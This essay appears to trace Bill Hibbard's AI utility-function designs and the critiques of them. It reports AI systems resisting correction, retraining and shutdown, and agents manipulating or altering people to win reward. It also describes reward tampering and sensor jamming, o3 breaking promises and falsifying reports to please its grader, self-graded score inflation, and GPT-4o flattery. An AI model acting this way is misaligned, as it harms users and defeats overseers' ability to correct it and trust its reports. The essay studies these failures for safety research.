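The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that a rewrite will change its later behaviour, so it rates all rewrites equally. Under Hibbard's tie-breaking rule it would leave itself alone, but under a different rule it might damage itself. Everitt and colleagues observed that Hibbard's proposition therefore also covers this unsafe agent. He had shown that at least one best policy makes no changes. They proved that for a realistic agent every best policy makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's equations already described a realistic agent, so this result strengthened his theorem without changing his design.

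They also pointed out that a realistic agent with a mistaken utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, as Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard in 2002.

### The limits Hibbard admitted

Hibbard wrote that "the demonstration is by examples rather than a proof" covering a broad class of agents. He also acknowledged that no known algorithm finds the most probable program, so a real agent would have to approximate it. He offered no guarantee about a physical machine, which might make mistakes or fail to stop others from tampering with it.

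He saw that the argument fails in a deterministic world. An agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything and has no reason to keep observing. The coin-toss world is deterministic between tosses, so the agent can stop observing for three steps at a time. This limit probably matters little in practice, since a real kitchen is never so predictable.

The specifications are a bigger problem. Hibbard noted that a specification might match nothing in the learned model, or might match several variables. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps exploring until it finds a match, which would at least be noticeable. Matching the wrong thing would be worse. For example, the agent might attach "John Smith's health" to his medical record, which it can edit, instead of to his body.

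Hibbard's short note the following year, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), considered agents whose models are inaccurate. He thought they would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

This is a reasonable answer about models that predict badly, but it doesn't solve the problem of the medical record. An agent could model both the man and the record accurately and still compute its utility from the record rather than from the man. Its predictions would all be correct, so more learning would not reveal the mistake. The smiley-face dispute had raised the same difficulty about labelled pictures, and in Hibbard's method it applies to the variables in a model instead.

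### A utility function that asks for delusion

Hutter, whose AIXI had been the critics' main target, took up Hibbard's idea four years later. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that Hibbard "argues convincingly" that an agent maximising a function of the world's state does not wirehead. They gave a simple formal version of the argument and found a gap in it.

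They divided the state of the world, $s$, into an inner state $\check{s}$ and a delusion $d_s$, which is whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor. For a chess program, the inner state includes the position on the board. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s}),$$

where $B(\check{s} \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to each inner state. The delusion has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the sensor.

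But the sensor is also part of the world, and a function of the whole state can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter gave the example

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'$ scores the game and $d_s$ turns that score into what the sensor reports. This function depends on the state of the world, as Hibbard recommended, and it is highest when the agent has jammed the sensor at its maximum.

Hibbard replied privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit from those in Ring and Orseau's theorem. They recorded this in a footnote and added that a similar argument seemed to apply to both kinds. The footnote doesn't give his reasons, but his own formula supports their warning. His utility function $u_{q_0}(h, z)$ may depend on the history $h$ as well as the internal states $z$, so a designer could ignore $z$ and use the latest reward. That would bring back the agent Ring and Orseau had criticised.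 Hibbard could fairly answer that he had told designers to specify things such as a person's health rather than a sensor reading. His protection against delusion therefore comes from choosing the right variable, which the model only makes possible.

Everitt and Hutter thought the main drawback was that somebody has to write the utility function by hand. That is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret. They preferred an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what its owner values, a form of value learning. But such an agent can falsify the evidence unless its designers take further precautions.

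In one example, a chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to its owner disliking losses and one-third to its owner wanting it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 in either case, or it can lose, which is worth −1 if the owner dislikes losses and 1 if the owner wants them. The program does best by losing on purpose and jamming its reward sensor at 1. Only an owner who wanted a loss would give that reward, so the program assigns a probability of 1 to having such an owner and values the result at 1.

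The remedy forbids any action that would make the rewards the program expects to see differ from those predicted by its present beliefs about the owner. Under those beliefs, losing brings a reward of −1 with probability two-thirds and 1 with probability one-third. A jammed sensor would show 1 every time, so the rule forbids jamming it. Losing is then worth $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the program prefers the neutral position. The rule adapts a principle that Armstrong had published in 2015. Designers don't need to list in advance which actions count as tampering.

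In a simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reward maximiser always falsified its reward. The rule limited the other agent to honest states under most settings. The theory covered only a single action followed by a single reward. Designers also still had to find starting beliefs about the owner that agreed with the agent's predictions of reward.

### From two examples to general conditions

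In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues called Hibbard's approach creative but said he had explained how it solves the delusion box problem only "in specific cases". Hibbard had said much the same. Everitt and his colleagues wanted to know which conditions make the approach work in general.

In a causal influence diagram, arrows connect an agent's actions to the things those actions affect and eventually to its reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from an action, through that thing, to the reward. A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a reason, so the diagrams can only show that a reason is absent.

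In one example, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its camera lens. Because the agent can increase its reward by changing what its camera shows, a reward maximiser will cover its view with fake diamonds before walking to the goal.

Everitt and colleagues restated Hibbard's proposal as a reward computed from the agent's beliefs, the summary of its history that it uses to make predictions. In their example, the fake diamonds move when the agent moves and disappear if it tries to add a fifth. The agent therefore has to track which diamonds are real to predict its observations well, and a reward based on its beliefs can exclude the fakes.

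Computing utility from a learned model creates a new risk, because the agent might influence the model that produces its beliefs. The risk depends on how the agent plans. If it takes future changes to its model into account, it may try to preserve the present model and so resist retraining. If it plans as though the model will never change, it has no reason to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

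The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. Hibbard's worry about specifications that match nothing thus became an explicit condition. He is among those thanked in the paper for discussions and suggestions.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

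These results concern agents that maximise a given function by definition. A neural network trained with rewards might learn to pursue the task, to pursue the reward itself, or to repeat behaviour that earned reward. Its behaviour may look the same in each case as long as the reward and the task agree. Researchers have recently begun to distinguish these possibilities in language models, though none of the experiments below used a utility function of Hibbard's kind.

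In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the others, the documents swapped the two preferences.

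Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference when the model chose whether to falsify reports. They also tested harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model sided with the grader more and more as training continued, while its choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little.

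This is good evidence that reward training can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes, but it comes from a single run without safety training. The method also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose. Pleasing a grader is also different from wireheading, since a model can do what the grader likes without altering the mechanism that produces the score.

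The effect may not be general. On 4 December 2026, a course participant, vigji, reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that it did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. That result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents were unsuitable. The two models may also really differ. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, since attention to reward is useful in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure such pressures during training.

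Other experiments gave models direct control over their reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model, Llama-3.1-8B, soon graded its one-sentence summaries at about 0.95 out of 1, while their measured quality was about 0.05. When an outside measure supplied the reward, quality was about 0.20.

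Part of this inflation was unrelated to reward, since models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades didn't affect their reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can exploit its reward and learn the task at the same time.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a wider set of four games, each with a built-in loophole, including one for reward tampering and one for self-evaluation. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

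Limiting the reward doesn't necessarily help. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments with a reward that works like hunger, so that the total an agent can receive has a fixed limit. The trained agents still learned to satisfy the signal directly in both tasks. A modest penalty for resetting the signal brought them back to the task. Such a penalty works only if the designer knows which action to penalize, and Hibbard had hoped that designers wouldn't need to know this if the agent had a good model of the world.

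## 2012 to 2015: Hibbard's admission of error and his redesigned agents

A good model of the world helps an agent avoid deceiving itself about people, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard's happiness design had always had this fault, and he admitted it in September 2012.

In his five-paragraph note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard wrote that the machine "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans", so that it can more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He said that he had repeated the 2001 idea in 2004 and 2008, and that a new paper superseded all three versions. He called the error an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter and Dewey had described. He didn't credit anyone who had criticised his own design.

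Hibbard again rejected the smiley-face argument. He said he had already explained why it was wrong, and that admitting "the true error" made the argument moot.

### How close the earlier critics had come

The error Hibbard admitted can occur even if the machine classifies everything correctly. In the smiley-face scenario, the machine mistakes something else for a happy person. In the scenario he described in 2012, the altered people are still people, and they may show every sign of being satisfied with their lives. He could therefore admit this error and still consistently deny the smiley-face one.

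Three of the earlier objections also involved changing people: Schoon's bliss-bots, Yudkowsky's euphoria drug and Powell's pleasure centres. Powell came closest to the general point when he told Hibbard that the machine could produce satisfaction directly. Hibbard had asked him why it would do something to people that they clearly would not want. The 2012 note implies that the machine would do it because people would then be easier to satisfy, which would earn it more reward.

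Schoon had also come close to the underlying reason. He wrote, in a footnote to the message that Hibbard answered in May 2003, that he saw happiness as a signal that someone has achieved a goal, not as a goal in itself. A machine that maximises the signal has a reason to produce it without the achievement. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a much later paper, makes a similar argument formally about an ideal agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward when something pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and nothing it observes could prove otherwise.

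Still, none of the three critics had stated the error as generally as Hibbard did in 2012. Schoon mentioned the bliss-bots in passing, in a message mostly about why a machine should understand where its values come from. Yudkowsky's best-known examples, the mannequins and the smiley faces, involve replacing people. In 2001 he had described a machine that wants to rewire its programmer's brain, but that was before he and Hibbard began arguing. Hibbard therefore had some reason to credit Hutter and Dewey, who had described the fault for a whole class of machines. But Schoon and Powell had objected to his own design, and he had told them they were mistaken, so he should have mentioned them too.

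The mathematics probably helped Hibbard see the fault. He had been working on Dewey's paper and the delusion box since 2011, and in his new equations he had to specify whose values the agent uses and when those people hold them. Once he had done that, he could see that the agent could change one of the terms in its own score.

Hibbard moved a little further towards Yudkowsky's position in his 2015 book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the 2001 design might lead machines to alter people "to increase their expressions of happiness", which is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about faces fixed in permanent smiles. A drawing in the book shows a machine that earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps him.

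Hibbard was right that the smiley-face argument no longer mattered for the 2001 design, since he had already abandoned that design. But the argument's more general lesson, that a machine can learn the wrong rule from correct examples, still applied to his replacement because it relied on a learned model of people.

### Why not write the values down?

Hibbard's new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, began with a circular problem. A machine needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful machine is safe only if it already has those values.

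Hibbard rejected the idea that designers should avoid the problem by writing the values down themselves, because Muehlhauser and Helm had surveyed the psychological literature and concluded that people can't accurately describe their own values. He retold one of their examples in the 2015 book. Researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face they preferred. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, but sometimes secretly gave him the other one instead. Many of the men who received the wrong photograph happily explained why they had preferred it.

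The experiment shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they lack stable preferences. Hibbard's design depends on that distinction, because it collects people's judgements of particular cases and ignores their explanations. He compared this with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had done better than programs that followed rules written by linguists. He expected that a machine would also learn values better from examples than from rules.

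### One agent that watches and one that acts

Hibbard divided the work between two agents. The first agent builds a model of the world, including everyone's values, and takes no actions. The second uses this model to decide what to do.

The model-builder picks the program that best explains its history, as in Hibbard's earlier work on model-based utility, but Hibbard now gave a program of $L$ bits a weight of $4^{-L}$. There are $2^L$ programs of that length, so weights of $2^{-L}$ would add up to 1 for each length and to infinity over all lengths. With the smaller weights, the total over all lengths is 1.

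This also let him show that the search for the best program must end. Suppose a program that lists everything the agent has observed is $n$ bits long. It reproduces the history with certainty, so its score is $4^{-n}$. Any longer program scores less, however well it fits, so the agent need only check programs of up to $n$ bits. The result is theoretical, because even with $n = 100$ there are more than $10^{30}$ programs to check.

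Hibbard then proved that the model-builder will report its model honestly. Its score depends only on the program and past history, so it can't improve the score by reporting falsely. It also makes no predictions about what people will do with the report, so it can't choose a report for its effects. Hibbard thought the result might look obvious but was worth proving because unintended behaviour is subtle.

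The model-builder still has to observe what happens when a machine acts in order to learn the effects of actions. Hibbard therefore proposed many "surrogate" agents of roughly human intelligence, which talk to people while the model-builder watches. In the 2015 version, each surrogate talks to only one person and never to another surrogate, so none can form a model of society.

Hibbard's assumption that the surrogates would be safe is the weakest part of the plan, because the proof covers only the model-builder. A developer would first have to build millions or billions of safe agents at about the human level, each with a close relationship to one person. These agents would be less dangerous than a superintelligence, but an agent that seeks one person's approval can manipulate that person without knowing anything about society.

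### Letting today's people judge tomorrow

The acting agent gets its utility from people's ratings, which it obtains by asking the people in its model. Hibbard's first version asks a modelled person, living in a possible future, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. He wrote this rating as

$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big),$$

where $d$ is the person, $z'$ is the future and $h_d(z')$ is what happens to that person in it. The first $z'$ specifies which version of the person gives the rating. In this formula, it is the version living in the future that the agent has created, so the agent can gain by changing that person's standards.

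Hibbard's repair was to replace the first $z'$ with $z_0$, the state of the world when designers switch the acting agent on:

$$u_d(z_0)\big(h_d(z')\big).$$

The agent now runs two copies of its model, one set in the present and one in the future. It lets the present version of the person explore the future through simulated sights and sounds, then asks that person to rate it.

Suppose the agent is considering three things it could do for Nadia, who runs a small bakery and is terrified of water.

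| What the agent does | Rating by Nadia as she would be then | Rating by Nadia as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her to open a second shop | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alters her brain so that sitting in an empty room delights her | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cures her fear so that she can swim with her children | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Under the first formula, the agent alters her brain, because 1.0 is the highest rating. After the repair, that plan is worth only 0.1, and the agent cures her fear instead. The repair therefore lets the agent change people in ways they would approve of beforehand. None of Hibbard's earlier revisions could distinguish curing her fear from altering her brain, because they all used people's satisfaction afterwards as the score.

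*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* proposes a similar change for ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposed agent judges future events by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by altering that function. According to the paper, this is a slight change, and most learners that plan with a model of the world could adopt it fairly easily.

Hibbard used the same idea to stop the agent from raising its average rating by creating happy new people, as a machine built to his six conditions of 2006 could have done. Only people on a list that the designers draw up at the start give ratings. He also put each rating through a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the agent attends more to people who are badly off. One suitable curve is $f(x) = x(3-x)/2$, which makes raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 worth 0.26, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9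 worth only 0.14.

The curve answers a question Hibbard left open in 2005, when he worried that one inconsolable person might take up all the machine's effort. If the agent maximised the lowest rating in the population and one person rated every future 0, nothing it did for anyone else would raise that minimum. With the curve, that person's rating does not affect the agent's choices, because it is the same whatever the agent does.

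### How safe is an agent with these ratings?

Hibbard wrote in 2012 that he "cannot offer a proof" that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He listed two weaknesses in people's ratings of possible futures: they would be looking at a future without living in it, and their values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. The first weakness matters more than he suggested, because each person would explore only a short stretch of the future. An agent choosing among many futures might favour one that seems good on a brief visit.

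He was nevertheless confident that the agent wouldn't cause human extinction, since every sane person would give extinction nearly the lowest possible rating. This is a good reason to think the agent wouldn't choose certain extinction, but it might accept a risk of it. Suppose people rate the present course 0.5, and another plan has a 95% chance of a future they rate 0.9 and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which they rate 0. The plan's expected rating is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent prefers it. It still prefers the plan when low ratings get extra weight from the curve above. People rate outcomes in this design, but they aren't asked how much risk they would accept to reach them.

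The ratings also come from the model, not from the people themselves. If the model is wrong about what someone would say of an unfamiliar future, the real person may have no chance to correct it before the agent acts. Hibbard answered in his book that long-married couples learn to finish each other's sentences, and that a machine could come to know people at least as well. That is plausible for everyday matters, but couples learn from situations that recur, and the agent might be considering a future unlike anything in its history.

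### The agent that would rather not ask

An agent that always follows the values of the people alive when it started will eventually be following the values of people who have died. Hibbard noticed this in 2012 and suggested that the agent periodically relearn people's values, but he thought letting its utility function change might be risky. By 2015 he thought leaving the function unchanged was the bigger risk, and asked whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the present world.

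The repair protects people's values from the agent, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop people from updating its goal. As Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard in 2002, an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. An agent that serves people's values as they were in 2030 would therefore have a reason to block a plan to have it relearn their values in 2035.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) analysed this problem for agents uncertain about what they should value. His main example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that considers "cake is good" and "death is good" equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is good. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the good option.

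| How the agent reasons | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges them by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| It does the same, but already knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes the three deaths, which are worth 3 with a probability of one half. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake. Its present values are divided, so it values that cake at only 0.5, and in the first row asking seems not worthwhile. The second row corrects this mistake, and the agent asks. But in the third row the agent avoids hearing the answer even though it can foresee it, because it formally remains undecided until somebody tells it. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be just as eager to hear "cake" and might manipulate people to get that answer.

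Armstrong's remedy was that an agent that knows what it will come to value must value it already. He called the rule "conservation of expected ethics". It says that no action may change the average of what the agent expects to believe about its values. He then found that even this was too weak. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option is easy, and expects to hear that the right option is the hard one. The odds of cake and death stay equal, so it obeys the rule, but it still prefers not to ask, because it would end up producing one good thing instead of an expected 1.5. The full rule must therefore hold given any fact $f$:

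$$E\big[P(C_u \mid f, a)\big] = P(C_u \mid f),$$

where $C_u$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function and $a$ is any action. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and he suspected that the rule might be too strict to be useful.

He therefore offered a simpler method, which makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When its programmers replace the utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent's utility becomes

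$$v - E(v \mid \text{change}) + E(u \mid \text{no change}).$$

If an agent expected 10 points under its old goal and expects 4 under the new one, it gets 6 extra points as compensation. Its expected total is 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or by bringing it about. The drawback is that the agent gives the new goal no weight until the change happens. A sweeping robot that will become a gardener tomorrow would dump its dirt on the flowerbeds today if that saved it a second.

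### Correction and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, published a related paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), at the same workshop in January 2015. They called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They pointed out that uncertainty about values doesn't guarantee this, because the designers may have made a mistake in the rule for resolving it. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learns from evidence what satisfies them. Its programmers assume they can stop it from doing harm by saying that they are dissatisfied. Instead, the agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better, then resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This example applies Schoon's bliss-bot objection to value learning.

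Soares and colleagues tested indifference on a shutdown button. An agent that expects more utility from continuing to run will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, while one that expects more from being shut down will try to get someone to press it. The researchers made the two expected utilities equal, much as Armstrong had done, and found that the agent could still misbehave.

In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. When the button is pressed, the agent gets as much utility as it would expect if nobody had pressed it. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 points either way and builds the arm.

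An agent with this adjustment also wouldn't give up anything, however small, to make the machines it builds obey the button. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Soares and colleagues said that even this simple version of the problem was "wide-open".

### Three histories in one utility function

Hibbard cited Armstrong's paper in his book and described the problem more broadly, as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. An agent may also have an incentive to remove a safety constraint that its designers added, since the constraint limits how much utility it can get. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an interview published by MIRI (the renamed Singularity Institute), he attributed the problem to "special" actions that designers require even though those actions don't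 maximise the agent's utility. The interviewer was Muehlhauser, whom Hibbard had thanked in the 2012 paper for helpful discussions.

His first step towards a solution was to separate three things that the earlier formulas had run together. He wrote the agent's utility as

$$u(h_m, h_x, h').$$

The agent learned its model from the history $h_m$. The people living at the end of the history $h_x$ rate the future $h'$. If the people of 2050 rate the world of 2050, then $h_x$ equals $h'$ and the agent has a reason to alter those people. In the repaired version, the people of 2030 rate the world of 2050, so $h_x$ equals $h_m$. Anyone dead by the end of $h_x$ contributes a rating of 0, which keeps the old safeguard against killing dissatisfied people.

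With three separate histories, a designer can decide when to update the model and when to update the people who judge. The function doesn't by itself ensure that the agent will accept these updates, so Hibbard also changed how the agent calculates the value of its actions.

### Agents that model themselves

Hibbard's earlier agents calculate the value of each possible action by considering all the futures that might follow. His "self-modelling" agent instead works out how well things went after each of its past actions, learns to predict this value for new actions, and picks the action with the highest prediction. He compared it with a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari video games by predicting its score.

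This method has two advantages. First, a machine with limited computing power can learn from experience that extra power led to better results, even though it can't simulate what it would decide with more. Hibbard cited research showing that a chess program's playing strength could be roughly predicted from how many moves ahead it searched. Second, the agent values each past action by the ratings of people who were living just before that action, so it already learns to predict changes in people's standards. Relearning values is therefore no longer a special action that conflicts with its goal.

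But this brings back the error of 2001. If later people rate later actions, the agent may learn that making people easy to please leads to high values. Hibbard added a filter to prevent this. After each action, the agent compares two ratings of the events that followed, one by people as they were before the action and one by people as they became. If the second rating is higher, which suggests that the action made people easier to please, the agent sets the action's value to 0.

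Hibbard proposed three tests and left the choice to the designer. The table applies them to two invented actions, using the change in rating at three later times.

| Change in rating at times 1, 2 and 3 | No increase at any time | Total not above 0 | No upward trend (changes weighted by 1, 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | Fails | Passes, at −0.10 | Passes, at −0.40 |
| −0.20, 0, +0.15 | Fails | Passes, at −0.05 | Fails, at +0.25 |

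The second action resembles an unpopular treatment that people gradually come to love, which is the kind of change the filter ought to catch. The test based on the total lets it through because early protest cancels later contentment. The strictest test catches both actions, but it would also catch many harmless ones. For example, if the agent taught adults to read, they would probably rate a town with a good library more highly, and the agent would then gain nothing from the lessons.

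This conflicts with Hibbard's own hopes for the design. He expected a machine guided by human values to give people better education, which would improve their values. But his filter measures only whether people become easier to please, so it treats changes made by teaching and by surgery alike. The happiness design didn't distinguish them either, though it rewarded both kinds of change, whereas the filter discourages them.

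The filter may also reject an action because of changes the action didn't cause. If a war ends in the same month that the agent repairs a bridge, people may rate everything more generously for years, and the bridge repair could fail the test. Hibbard treated the difference in ratings as the effect of the action and didn't describe a way to separate the action's effect from that of other events.

### What Hibbard said he couldn't prove

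In 2012 Hibbard had proved that an agent with enough computing power won't choose to rewrite its utility function. He now explained why the proof doesn't cover the self-modelling agent. That agent has to approximate its calculations, it doesn't evaluate actions by looking ahead, and it sometimes acts at random so that rivals can't predict it. It is also part of the physical world, where something could damage or reprogram it.

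He thought some of these gaps would remain in any design. An agent's model of the world is always approximate, and physicists haven't finished working out the laws of nature, so nobody can be certain what a physical machine will do. He concluded that designers should estimate the chance of failure and try to reduce it. For example, they could keep the acting agent switched off until the errors in the model fell below a fixed limit. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the most serious errors concern situations that haven't happened yet.

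Near the end of the chapter on self-modelling agents, Hibbard wrote that he had "an ethical obligation to point out a weakness" of the proposal, which was its complexity. He listed eight parts, most of which he had added to deal with a particular problem, and said that such a complicated proposal probably contained errors. He also called the design collectivist and intrusive, and said that this went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. Under its system of ratings, a majority could oppress a minority, and he noted that the Nazis had come to power in a democracy.

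After defending a simple design for about a decade, Hibbard published a complicated one along with a list of its faults. The list makes the new design easier to criticise than the 2001 column, because a critic can point to a particular term or test, such as the filter, and show where it fails.

### When people supply the reward

Nobody has built Hibbard's agents, but companies do train language models on people's ratings, and a model can raise its ratings by influencing the people who give them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Users in trials before the release had seemed to like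 the new version.

This is a mild case of the fault Hibbard admitted. The ratings came from real people who were sincerely pleased, so measuring their approval more accurately wouldn't have revealed the problem. But the case doesn't show that the model planned to influence anyone, since training may have strengthened a habit of agreeing just because people tended to reward it.

Other recent experiments are less like Hibbard's case. The version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied followed its estimate of what its grader would reward, but the grader was a program. The models that Africa and Ting trained graded themselves and inflated their marks, so they had no separate grader to persuade. Africa and Ting noted in 2025 that researchers had discussed wireheading at length in theory but had demonstrated it in few experiments.

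Hibbard's redesign suggests that one way to tell flattery from help is to judge an answer by what the person wanted before reading it. Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a secure job and put their savings into a restaurant. They may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up, even though, if asked beforehand, they would probably have said they wanted an honest one. A rating collected after the conversation can't show the difference, because the person giving it has already read the flattery.

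## 2012 to 2015: whether a machine that understands human values would follow them

Hibbard's redesigned agents would learn what people value and then act on it. A few months before he published the design, he discussed that idea at length with Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute. Their *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), which ran from 8 April to 7 July, began with six statements that both accepted. They agreed, for example, that artificial general intelligence was likely this century, that it could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity or destroy it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

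Hibbard thought the institute was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He argued that people learn the values of those they live with, so a much more intelligent machine should be able to learn them too. He added that people are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world, such as AIXI's, includes a model of what they value. Yudkowsky had even assumed, in his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, that a machine could predict how people's values would develop. On 16 April Hibbard made the general claim that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values.

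Muehlhauser largely agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe people out. He compared getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

He illustrated this with the Golem Genie, a thought experiment from his paper with Helm. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce whatever utility function people give it. If they tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. Hibbard answered that reasonable people wouldn't value such a universe, so a machine with an accurate model of their values wouldn't either. That is true of a machine whose goal comes from the model, but the genie's goal comes from the instruction people gave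 it.

Muehlhauser therefore asked how anyone would write "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" as a utility function. He thought that people didn't know what they meant by the phrase, which was a worse problem than imprecision. For example, it was unclear whether an uploaded mind counts as human, and whether someone's values are the signals in the brain's reward system or what that person would want after reflection. He said he couldn't explain this in conversation, let alone to a machine, and he thought that building an AI that could take such a goal at all would be even harder. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

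### Would extinction get the lowest score?

On 9 May Hibbard tried to avoid these questions. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible utility, so the machine's utility function will do the same under a broad range of methods for combining people's values. He asked how such a machine could be likely to cause extinction. Muehlhauser raised three objections on 10 June, and Hibbard answered them two weeks later.

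| Muehlhauser's objection | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| Most people think some fates are worse than death | He now claimed only that extinction would get nearly the lowest value |
| Some people, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think extinction would be better than the present | Benatar's view does not express human values accurately, because natural selection made people want to survive |
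| A powerful and literal-minded machine could obey a rule against letting people die in ways nobody intended, as in the story *With Folded Hands* | The story isn't about extinction, and the robots' orders in it are not a serious attempt to combine people's values |

Hibbard also withdrew the word "broad" because Muehlhauser had taken him to mean almost any method of combining values. Muehlhauser apologised for the misreading and accepted the new wording about extinction.

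The objection about Benatar is weak if the machine averages people's ratings. If one person in a thousand rates extinction 1 and everyone else rates it 0, the average is only 0.001. But Hibbard's answer led Muehlhauser to ask whether Hibbard's "human values" included only evolved drives or also the conclusions people reach by thinking. Hibbard ended the dialogue without answering. The choice matters for his design because a person's evolved drives and reasoned conclusions can lead to different ratings of the same future.

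The objection about literal-mindedness is stronger. A machine that must prevent extinction needs some test for whether humans still exist. If frozen embryos pass the test, it could keep a thousand of them in a freezer and use everyone else's atoms for other purposes. Hibbard could reply that people would rate this future very low, and that a machine that consulted an accurate model of them would predict that. But then the machine is safe because the whole method of learning and using people's values has worked, and the agreement about extinction adds little protection of its own.

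The revised wording reappeared in the paper on Hibbard's redesign, published later that year, so the qualification probably came from this exchange.

The dialogue may also have contributed to a bigger admission by Hibbard. On 27 June Muehlhauser listed other futures that people would hate, including one in which machines maximise happiness by altering the brain's dopamine system and leave everyone lying on the ground attached to drips. Less than three months later, Hibbard admitted that his 2001 machine would modify people. But he had been working on Dewey's paper for much longer, and he didn't mention Muehlhauser's message in the admission.

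### A machine that serves a few people

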